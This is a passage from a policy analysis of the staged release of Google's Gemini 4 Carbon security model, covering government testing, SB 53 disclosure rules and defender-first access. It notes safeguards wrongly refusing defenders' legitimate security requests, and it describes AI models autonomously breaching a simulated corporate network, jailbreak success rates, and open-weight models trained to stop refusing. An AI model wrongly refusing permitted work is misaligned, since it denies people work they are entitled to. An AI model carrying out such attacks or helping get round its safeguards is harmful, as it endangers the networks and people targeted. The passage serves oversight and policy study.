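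Even an excellent outside test of Argon would leave open how dangerous Carbon is, given how much better Carbon is at exploiting flaws.

### The US government's voluntary process

According to TrustList's summary of Kavukcuoglu's Carbon announcement, Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. This most likely means testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

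CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the agreements in May. NIST (2026) writes that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can evaluate national security risks thoroughly. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI therefore has better access to models than most private testers do.

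The public gets much less information. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of AI, none of which requires publishing results. CAISI does not appear to have published any for Carbon. In its statement that it was taking part, Google did not say whether CAISI finished before the wide release on 10 November, what CAISI found, or whether Google changed anything in response. Because the process is voluntary, Google could have released Carbon even if CAISI had objected.

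CAISI does publish some evaluations, including a critical 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation. A developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model without safeguards can decline to lend the next one, which gives CAISI a reason to be discreet. This arrangement may be good for national security, since officials learn things they otherwise couldn't, but it does little to help a hospital find out whether criminals could use Carbon against it.

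### The UK institute's Zero Energy test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much more informative test on 1 December, but it covered three OpenAI models and none from Google. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the models' results on Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range (a simulated company network) that AISI has built. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models.

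In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's easier ranges, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

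The test is more realistic without a planted route. Designers who plant one know that the network can be broken into and roughly how. An intruder at a real company has no guarantee that a route exists and may spend days on an idea that leads nowhere.

The two newer models succeeded every time they were able to finish:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Cost of the median solve |
|---|---|---|---|
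| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

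These were repeated attempts on one network. Argon's 12 successes in Google's tests reportedly came in 12 simulated attacks, so the matching numbers measure different things. Repeated successes show that a model is reliable against one set of defences, but it might fail against different ones.

The cost is strikingly low even if real networks are much harder to attack. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only one run out of ten, at $168 per run, an attacker would pay about $1,700 per success, compared with $100,000 for the hypothetical attack discussed earlier. But this assumes that the attacker can keep trying, and a company that notices the first attempt may make the next nine much harder.

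Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network in Zero Energy, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Because of the head start, the times in the table may be too short even for an unwatched network. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models.

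AISI's test does well on the four questions. AISI chose the test, had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards before the public release, and published the results itself. It still depended on OpenAI for that version, as almost any tester of a commercial model would.

OpenAI judges that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its framework, and AISI said its test results support that view. No outside body has published a similar check of Google's finding on Argon, or any finding on whether Carbon has reached the cyber CCL.

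Carbon would probably have had a good chance of solving Zero Energy. It beat GPT-6 Astra on all three of Google's published cyber benchmarks, most clearly in exploitation, and GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

But those benchmarks test one step at a time, while in Zero Energy a model has to decide its own steps and keep going for many hours. Carbon might be better at each step but worse at choosing the next one. Testing Carbon would not take long, because AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November.

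AISI may have tested one of the Gemini 4 models privately. Google said in November 2025 that it had given AISI early access to Gemini 3. AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after testing ended, and it could take as long to publish results on a Google model, or never publish them.

### General capability scores and the question of replication

Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, has tested both Gemini 4 models. On 30 September, it gave Argon 53 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as GPT-6 Astra. TrustList lists a score of 59 for Carbon on version 5.0 of the index. Artificial Analysis probably got early access to both models from Google, because it published Argon's score while only selected users had that model, and Carbon's score was available by 29 October, before the public could use Carbon.

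Artificial Analysis chooses its own tests and publishes its own scores, so it does well on two of the four questions. However, its index measures general capability, so a model that reasons better and makes fewer mistakes will usually score higher, whether or not it refuses to help attackers. If two models have equally weak safeguards, the one with the higher score is probably more dangerous.

Ordinary customers have tested Carbon too. A programmer who writes as paddo tried it on repairs to his own code the day after the wide release. *Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) reports 17 clean runs out of 20, one more than Argon. With so few runs, that difference could easily be luck. The test also covered everyday programming, so it is at most weak evidence about the security skills Google advertised.

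Nobody outside Google appears to have published a repeat of Carbon's three cyber benchmark scores. TrustList comes closest to complaining about this. It lists the scores but does not store them in its records because they are Google's own evaluations, as Google's launch post states. TrustList does not suggest that anyone tried to reproduce the scores and failed.

An outsider with a normal account couldn't properly repeat the tests, because Carbon's guardrails could lower the scores. Testers would also need the same model version, tools, and limits on time and attempts, and they would depend on Google for most of these.

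### What California's SB 53 requires

Most of this testing and disclosure is voluntary, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure. The law covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on developers, such as Google, with annual revenue above $500 million. Carbon is very likely a frontier model, because the law counts computing used for later modifications as well as for the original training.

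A developer of Google's size has to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Part of the report is basic product information, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The safety part must summarise:

- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, and their results
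- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps the developer took to follow its framework for that model.

The developer can put all this in a model card. The developer may leave out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe what kind of information it left out and why, as far as those concerns allow.

SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outsiders were involved in testing a model, but a company could comply by reporting that none were. The law also doesn't explicitly require the developer to name the testers or publish their reports.

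The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that made skilled criminals ten times more productive might reach Google's cyber CCL without posing a catastrophic risk under this definition, because the criminals would still be directing the attacks.

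### Whether a release to selected defenders counts

The timing of Google's duty depends on how SB 53 defines "deploy". A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model.

The definition doesn't mention the public, payment or a minimum number of users. Cyber defenders outside Google are third parties, and on 28 October Google began making Carbon available to some of them. Unless the exception applies, Google deployed Carbon that day and should already have published a transparency report.

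Whether the exception applies depends on Google's primary purpose, and the company gave two purposes. It wanted feedback to refine the safeguards, which sounds like evaluation. It also wanted to give defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws, which is ordinary use. A bank's security team that spends two weeks fixing the bank's software with Carbon and then sends Google a page of comments is mainly using the model. If the team spends the two weeks trying to break Carbon's safeguards, it is evaluating the model.

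Google could reasonably argue that the whole restricted period was a trial, because it planned to adjust the safeguards before selling the model widely. A critic could answer that almost every company collects feedback from its first customers, so under this reading a developer could postpone its report just by calling them testers. The critic's reading fits the words "primary purpose" better, especially because Google presented early access as a benefit to defenders. But the text has no rule for weighing two purposes and no mention of staged releases.

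Approved partners had Argon almost two weeks before the date on its model card, which is consistent with the more lenient reading of the law. This doesn't show how Google's lawyers interpret the law, since the company could have published the required information somewhere else first.

The wide release that Kavukcuoglu announced on 10 November was deployment under any interpretation. Google would also struggle to argue that Carbon was only a minor modification of Argon, because it had called Carbon its strongest model.

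Google appears to have written a model card for Carbon, although Google DeepMind's index did not list one on 23 November. On 11 November, paddo quoted the card's description of Carbon as "based on Gemini 4 Argon". Google may have met its duty under SB 53 if the card was public by the time of the wide release and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

The quoted phrase also suggests, but doesn't prove, that Carbon and Argon share a foundational training run. If they do, Google's FSF may not have required a new full assessment of Carbon, and a summary of Carbon's risk assessments might mostly describe Argon's.

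### Complaints about Google's disclosure

Well before Gemini 4, critics had complained about how little Google disclosed. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told TechCrunch that the document was sparse and late, and that it made Google's public safety commitments impossible to verify. Google had called the model an "experimental" release, although the public could already use it.

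In Seoul in 2024, Google signed international commitments under which companies were to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics were involved in assessing risks. The campaign group PauseAI asked Google to specify which government agencies and independent organisations had tested each model, and when. It also asked Google to define a model as deployed once the public can use it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its commitments.

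Google defended its record, saying its models undergo rigorous checks, including by AISI and other third parties. When it announced Gemini 3 that November, it named AISI and three private testers: Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Dreadnode specialises in AI for offensive security, so its involvement was relevant to cyber capabilities. Naming the testers answered the simplest part of the complaint, but the list doesn't show which tests each group ran, whether the safeguards were on, or what the group found.

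The October report on Argon addresses Wildeford's complaints better, since it is long and came out in the month of the wide release. It also covers outside testing separately for each type of misuse, which should make it easier to see what outsiders did on cyber. To address PauseAI's complaints as well, Google would have to name the testers in those sections and say when they did the work. For readers to judge the cyber result, Google would also have to report what access the testers had and where they disagreed with the company.

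PauseAI's definition of deployment would have helped Google, because Carbon wouldn't have counted as deployed on 28 October, when the public couldn't use it. SB 53 is stricter, since a model can count as deployed with a single outside user.

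## The argument for giving defenders access first

Google let selected defenders use Gemini 4 Carbon for 13 days before selling it more widely. It explained why mainly in its descriptions of the Fairwind Program, its trusted-access programme for defenders. On the programme's public page, *Fairwind Program*, Google DeepMind promises partners "a critical head start against cyber threats" and warns that the abilities that help people find and fix flaws can be just as powerful a threat in the wrong hands.

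Flynn (2026), a Google vice president for security and privacy, made a similar case in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* when Google launched the programme on 2 September. He wrote that early access gives defenders "a vital adaptation window" before attackers can exploit new capabilities, but he was discussing Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, an earlier and smaller model. For Carbon, Kavukcuoglu gave the further reason that Google wanted to adjust the safeguards before the wide release.

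Google has not set this out as a formal argument, but it comes down to five claims:

1. Carbon's skills help attackers as well as defenders.
2. Defenders who get Carbon early will fix flaws that attackers would otherwise use.
3. Vetting keeps attackers out in the meantime.
4. Early use helps Google improve the safeguards.
5. After that, Google can release Carbon widely at an acceptable risk.

Few people would dispute the first claim, given Carbon's scores for finding, exploiting and patching flaws. The other claims are less certain, and they are not equally important. If Google learned nothing from the early users, those users would still have gained 13 days. If one of them was an attacker, the restricted release would have done harm, because early users could get a version with fewer guardrails than the public one.

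### What Fairwind partners get, and on what terms

Flynn lists three kinds of organisation that get priority: governments and national cyber authorities; operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, telecoms companies, energy suppliers and banks; and technology platforms whose software many others depend on. Fairwind had more than 650 partners at its launch, but only some of them got access to Carbon on 28 October.

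An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team, so it needs to be a Google Cloud customer. Google then checks the organisation's security history and ethical record. Some partners get exclusive access to "Gemini for cyber", Google's models for finding and patching flaws. They can use these models in CodeMender, an agent for repairing code, so they don't have to build their own tools.

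Partners may use the models for authorised threat simulation (attacking a network with its owner's permission), reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and malware analysis, as long as the work serves defence or academic research. An ordinary filter might block these tasks.

Google's public description lists permitted tasks but not which safeguards it relaxes. Kovacs reported that vetted defenders could use Argon without guardrails. For Carbon, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) mentions a specialised cybersecurity version with "fewer guardrails", which stayed available through Fairwind after the wide release. The partners, who had Carbon first, therefore kept an advantage after 10 November because they still have a version that is less restricted in helping with security work.

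### Whether 13 days is long enough

A head start protects people only if defenders find a flaw, write a patch and get it installed before an attacker uses the flaw. Carbon finds flaws and writes patches quickly, but people still do much of the work of getting those patches installed.

A hypothetical software company gets Carbon on 28 October. It spends two days setting up accounts and two more scanning its code, which turns up 200 flaws. Its engineers can review ten of Carbon's patches a day, so they review 90 in the remaining nine days. If 71% of the patches are good, as on CWE-bench, the company has about 64 fixes by 10 November. A faster model would hardly help, because even if Carbon found all 200 flaws instantly, the engineers would have time to review only 20 more patches.

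Installation takes longer still. If the company releases a patch on day 8, and half of the customers who haven't yet installed it do so every 30 days, only about 11% of customers will have installed it by day 13.

The result depends a lot on the type of software. A company that runs a website on its own servers can patch it in an afternoon, so 13 days may be plenty. Browsers usually update themselves, so their makers can also reach most users quickly. A flaw in a shared software library takes longer to fix, because every product that includes the library needs a new version. Hospitals and power companies often have to wait for planned maintenance to patch critical equipment, and may have to test the patch first. Google gives some of these organisations priority because an attack on them would be so harmful, but they are among the least able to use the 13 days.

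Flynn writes that defenders using Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber can generate verified patches "in minutes" instead of spending weeks fixing flaws by hand. Even if the same is true of Carbon, the claim covers only the time needed to write and check a patch. Customers may take much longer to install it.

Google can fairly reply that defenders benefit even if they don't finish in 13 days, since each flaw they fix is one fewer for attackers to use. The deadline is also less strict than it looks, because Google released Carbon to the public on 10 November with its guardrails on. An attacker who can't get past those guardrails gains little from the release, and defenders can keep working for as long as the guardrails hold.

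Patches released during the restricted period also carry less risk than later ones, because attackers could not use Carbon to work out from a patch which flaw it fixed.

Some defenders had much longer with the earlier model, Argon. In *Gemini 4 Carbon: erst für Cyber-Verteidiger*, Patrick Cornelißen (2026) writes that on 19 August Wiz used Argon to find a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. That was 55 days before Argon's wide release and six weeks before Google announced the model. Google owns Wiz, so this doesn't show that outside partners got the same advantage. Google's teams also used Carbon before its announcement and may have had more than 13 days to repair Google's products, while partners that joined after 28 October had less.

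### Whether defenders fix the flaws that attackers would find

Large programs have many flaws, and an attacker needs only one. If attackers and defenders searched at random, they would often find different flaws, and much of the defenders' work would not hinder the attackers.

Models probably don't search for flaws at random, and a flaw that one can find is often within reach of another. Quartz (2026) reports a July test on Chrome's V8 in which Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an earlier security model, found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Other models in the test found all but ten of the 55.

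This overlap supports Google's claim that defenders will fix flaws attackers would otherwise use. If an attacker later searches the same code with a similar model, defenders may already have fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. The overlap should be even greater when both sides use Carbon.

But the same figures suggest that exclusive access gives defenders only a limited advantage. Both defenders and attackers could have found 45 of the 55 flaws with other models, and only the other ten depended on the restricted model. The result may be different for Carbon, which is much stronger than those models. Attackers could also still do a lot of damage with ten unknown flaws in a browser that billions of people use.

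### Who is left out

Fairwind suits organisations with a security team, a Google Cloud account and someone to handle the paperwork. A company with 20 employees usually has no security team. Someone who maintains a free software library in the evenings may have none of the three, even if banks and hospitals depend on the library.

Google's main answer is that these people benefit indirectly. Flynn argues that securing widely used software protects "millions of downstream users at once". A small shop doesn't need access to Carbon if the maker of its payment software has already used Carbon to fix the software. Google forbids partners to share or resell access to its models, but this rule doesn't stop them from sending a patch to a volunteer maintainer.

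Receiving many patches at once from well-funded companies can be a burden for a volunteer maintainer, because Carbon's patches don't always work and each one needs checking. A maintainer with direct access could ask the model to test a patch against a working exploit, rather than having to trust the sender or check it by hand.

Google also lets any Google Cloud customer use CodeMender with publicly available models. Its charity, Google.org, has given $36 million to 35 cyber clinics in the United States, which have provided free help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and public utilities. That is less than $29,000 for each organisation, which might pay for a thorough check but not for a permanent security team.

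Small firms could buy Carbon themselves from 10 November, and the price is unlikely to stop them. Franzen gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens. At that rate, a firm could have Carbon read 50 million tokens of code and write two million tokens of findings and patches for $120. A bigger problem is that the public version may refuse to write exploits, so small firms may be unable to confirm which findings are real.

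The short restriction is a point in Google's favour here. Every extra week would have given the selected partners more time but also kept Carbon from everyone else with software to repair.

### Whether vetting keeps attackers out

Google sets sensible conditions, but each leaves a gap:

| Condition | What it makes harder | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on the organisation | Joining through a fake company | A dishonest employee of a real one |
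| Phishing-resistant sign-in for each user | Using a stolen password | Misuse by the account's owner |
| Access only for internal security teams | Casual use by other staff | Misuse within those teams |
| Tracking of employees' access and use by the partner | Misuse that leaves no record | Misuse that the partner overlooks |

It made sense for Google to start with a subset of partners because small risks add up across many of them. In a hypothetical case where each partner had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an attacker in during the restricted period, giving Carbon to all 650 would have created a 48% chance of at least one break-in, compared with about 5% for 50 partners.

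Governments are a harder case because some of them attack other countries' networks as well as defending their own. A national cyber agency could pass any background check on its security and still work alongside teams that want reliable exploits. Google's terms allow only defensive and research use, but it would be hard to detect if a team that found a flaw in order to fix it passed it to another team to use in an attack.

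Google may also see less of what partners do than of what ordinary customers do. According to Cornelißen, it offers zero data retention to Fairwind partners that use a model directly as a managed service. A bank has good reason to want this, since its conversations with Carbon could include a list of its unrepaired security flaws. But if Google keeps no record of those conversations, it can't check them later for signs of misuse and has to rely on checks that run while the model is answering and on the partner's own records.

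For the argument to work, vetting only has to make the average early user much less likely to attack anyone than the average member of the public, and Google's conditions almost certainly do that. The conditions do less to limit the damage if one early user turns out to be an attacker, because that person could get the version with fewer guardrails.

### What Google learned by 10 November

Google does not appear to have published a detailed account of what the defenders reported, which safeguards it changed before the wide release, or whether the changes worked. It may have made important improvements and kept them private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or whether little changed during a fixed waiting period.

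Google could have given useful evidence without revealing how its filters work. It could have published how often the safeguards blocked defenders' harmless requests on 28 October and 10 November, and how often jailbreaks succeeded on the same dates. Readers would need both rates for each date, because simply loosening the filter would reduce the blocking of harmless requests but let more jailbreaks succeed.

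Thirteen days is long enough to collect such figures. If the share of defenders' requests that the safeguards wrongly blocked fell from 60% to 30%, about 100 requests from each date would be enough to show the change was real. A fall in jailbreak success from 2% to 1% would take about 1,200 attempts on each date to detect, but a team of testers with automated tools could make that many in a day or two.

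Fairwind partners do real security work, so they can show Google which legitimate requests look dangerous. They are much less able to show whether the safeguards resist jailbreaks, because they have little reason to attempt any, especially if they already have a version with fewer guardrails. To test the public safeguards against determined attackers, Google would need people who were trying to break them, and it could hire those people without giving any defender early access.

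The relaxed version also makes it harder to learn about wrongful refusals, because partners who use it don't encounter the public filters and so can't report their mistakes. Google could run the public filters in the background and record what they would have blocked, but for partners with zero data retention it might get only totals or whatever the partners chose to report.

The claim that early use improves the safeguards is plausible for wrongful refusals but weak for jailbreaks, and Google has published little that would let anyone check either. This matters for the final claim, that the wide release was acceptable. Carbon may well have been safe enough to sell on 10 November. If it was, Google's own testing and the safeguards Carbon inherited from Argon were probably more responsible than anything Google learned from defenders in two weeks.

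Google also promised a wide release "as soon as possible" without saying in advance what would have made it wait longer. It could have set a condition, such as not releasing Carbon until partners had patched the most serious flaws they had found in widely used software. Without one, it is hard to say what would have counted as a failed trial.

### The libsignal proofs

The clearest public example of defensive work with Carbon came on the day of the wide release. Kovacs reports that Google DeepMind used agents built on the model to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the open-source library that handles encryption for the messaging app Signal.

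In the earlier example of the image program, a tester might try captions of 300, 5,000 and 100,000 characters to see whether any crashed it. A proof of this kind would show that the program never writes past its 256 reserved characters, whatever length the file declares. If the proof is correct, nobody has to look for that type of flaw in that piece of code again. A head start would be more valuable if defenders could use it to rule out whole classes of flaws instead of removing them one by one.

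The guarantee covers only the statement that the agents proved. A program proven never to write past its reserved memory might still show a private caption to the wrong person. A proof also applies to a particular version of the code, and usually depends on assumptions about the programming language and the computer. It can't protect a Signal user whose phone an attacker already controls, or who has been talking to an impostor.

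Another limitation of the libsignal work as evidence for a staged release is that Google DeepMind did it, rather than a Fairwind partner. It shows that Carbon can do valuable defensive work, but Google could have done the same without releasing the model to anyone. It also doesn't show how many flaws the partners fixed during their 13 days. Still, it is a good example of help for people outside the programme, since anyone who uses Signal may benefit without having access to Carbon.

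### How Anthropic and OpenAI have approached the same problem

Anthropic gave defenders a strong security model and withheld it from the public before Google did. As Cornelißen points out, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, with relaxed safeguards, to the partners in its Project Glasswing. An early version of Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview, was one of the models in the original ExploitGym study.

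Anthropic decides who gets Mythos mainly by trust. Vetted partners can use it, and the public gets other models, such as Claude Fable 5. Google gave some users early access to the main version of Carbon, then released it 13 days later to everyone who could pay. The specialised version stays in Fairwind, where access also depends on trust.

Separation by time works if defenders can fix enough flaws before the release date. Separation by trust has no deadline, so it suits hospitals and power companies better, but the vetting has to stay reliable for months or years instead of two weeks. It also permanently denies small firms and volunteers the most useful version. Google combined the two approaches, which limited how long outsiders had to wait for Carbon while keeping its least guarded version from them.

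OpenAI has argued for a "defender's window", a period in which defenders can use an advanced capability that attackers don't yet have. This is close to Flynn's "adaptation window". The window for a particular flaw closes when an attacker can get enough help from any source to exploit it. Google controls when Carbon goes on sale, but not what other companies release. If another company had released an equally capable model with weak safeguards on the fourth day, the window would have closed then, and the remaining nine days would have protected nobody.

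### Rival models and open weights

Carbon's rivals were close behind it in general ability. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. If that index were the only measure, withholding Carbon would seem to achieve almost nothing.

The gap was much wider in exploitation. On ExploitGym, Carbon scored more than 12 percentage points higher than both GPT-6 Astra and Argon, which was already on sale. If attackers could have used all of these models freely, restricting access to Carbon denied them a real improvement in the skill that matters most to them.

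But attackers can't use AI models freely, and how often a model complies with their requests may matter more than its skill. Suppose one model can build 55% of the exploits an attacker wants but complies with only 5% of requests, while another can build 42% but complies with half. A single request would have about a 3% chance of producing a working exploit with the first model and 21% with the second, so withholding the first would do little to stop this attacker. Such a gap is plausible, since FAR.AI compared four companies' models in July and found large differences in how much a jailbreak cost.

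Open-weight models are a more lasting problem. Anyone can download them and use them without an account, so no company can vet users or watch for misuse. Users can also train the models to stop refusing requests. When an open-weight model matches Carbon at exploitation, attackers will have that skill no matter how well Google guards Carbon.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, compares Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with other models. The British and American government institutes used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete exploit.

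That is the right skill to measure, because Carbon improved on Argon most there. But the assessment can't show whether open-weight models have caught up with Carbon, because Google announced Carbon three months after the assessment. Scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym also aren't interchangeable. To estimate how much time defenders have, the institutes would need to run Carbon and each new open-weight model on the same test. The time between Carbon's release and that of the first open-weight model to match it would be the most that Google's restrictions could give defenders.

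If that gap turned out to be six months, everyone would have until late April 2027 to prepare for attackers with Carbon's skill and no guardrails. Only Fairwind partners would have had access for the first 13 days, about 7% of that time, so their early access would matter much less than how well people used the months that followed.

Delaying wide access is useful if defenders use the time to repair software, although critics could say that restriction is pointless if open-weight models will catch up anyway. The approach of those models makes repairs more urgent, but it also weakens the case for a long restriction, because small firms and volunteers would lose part of the limited time they have to repair their own software. This reasoning favors a short head start followed by a well-guarded wide release over either no head start or a long one.

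### What observers said

Few independent observers seem to have assessed Google's case for restricting Carbon. Most coverage dealt with benchmark scores, prices and the fact that most people couldn't use the model yet.

O'Shei came closest to endorsing the reasoning, since he attributed the closed trial to Carbon's ability to confirm flaws by exploiting them. He also thought the low price suggested that Google wanted customers to run Carbon continuously on large codebases. In his view, the real test would be whether Carbon behaved as well in production as Google had reported.

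Cornelißen pointed out that outsiders couldn't check Google's claims about Carbon's behaviour during the restricted period, when only people in the programme could use it. This is a fair criticism of any staged release, because the public learns about a model's weaknesses later unless the early users are free to publish what they find.

Carbon's gain over Argon in exploitation is hard to call slight, although *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) reports that Ars Technica described Carbon as only a slightly improved version of Argon. If that were true of its cyber skills, Google would have had little reason to withhold Carbon when Argon was already on sale.

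Other comments concern such releases in general or earlier models. In July, Popa and Flynn defended Google's decision to limit Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, saying it would give defenders a head start while "mitigating against broader misuse". Both work for Google, so their defence is not independent support. Quartz cites CNBC's view that the July release put Google in a position to catch up with Anthropic in automated code defence. A company can restrict a model for safety and still benefit commercially, and Fairwind brings governments, hospitals and banks to Google Cloud.

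None of these comments on Carbon comes from a Fairwind partner describing its own work with the model. Partners could say how many flaws they fixed before 10 November, how many of those fixes their customers had installed, and whether Google acted on their complaints.
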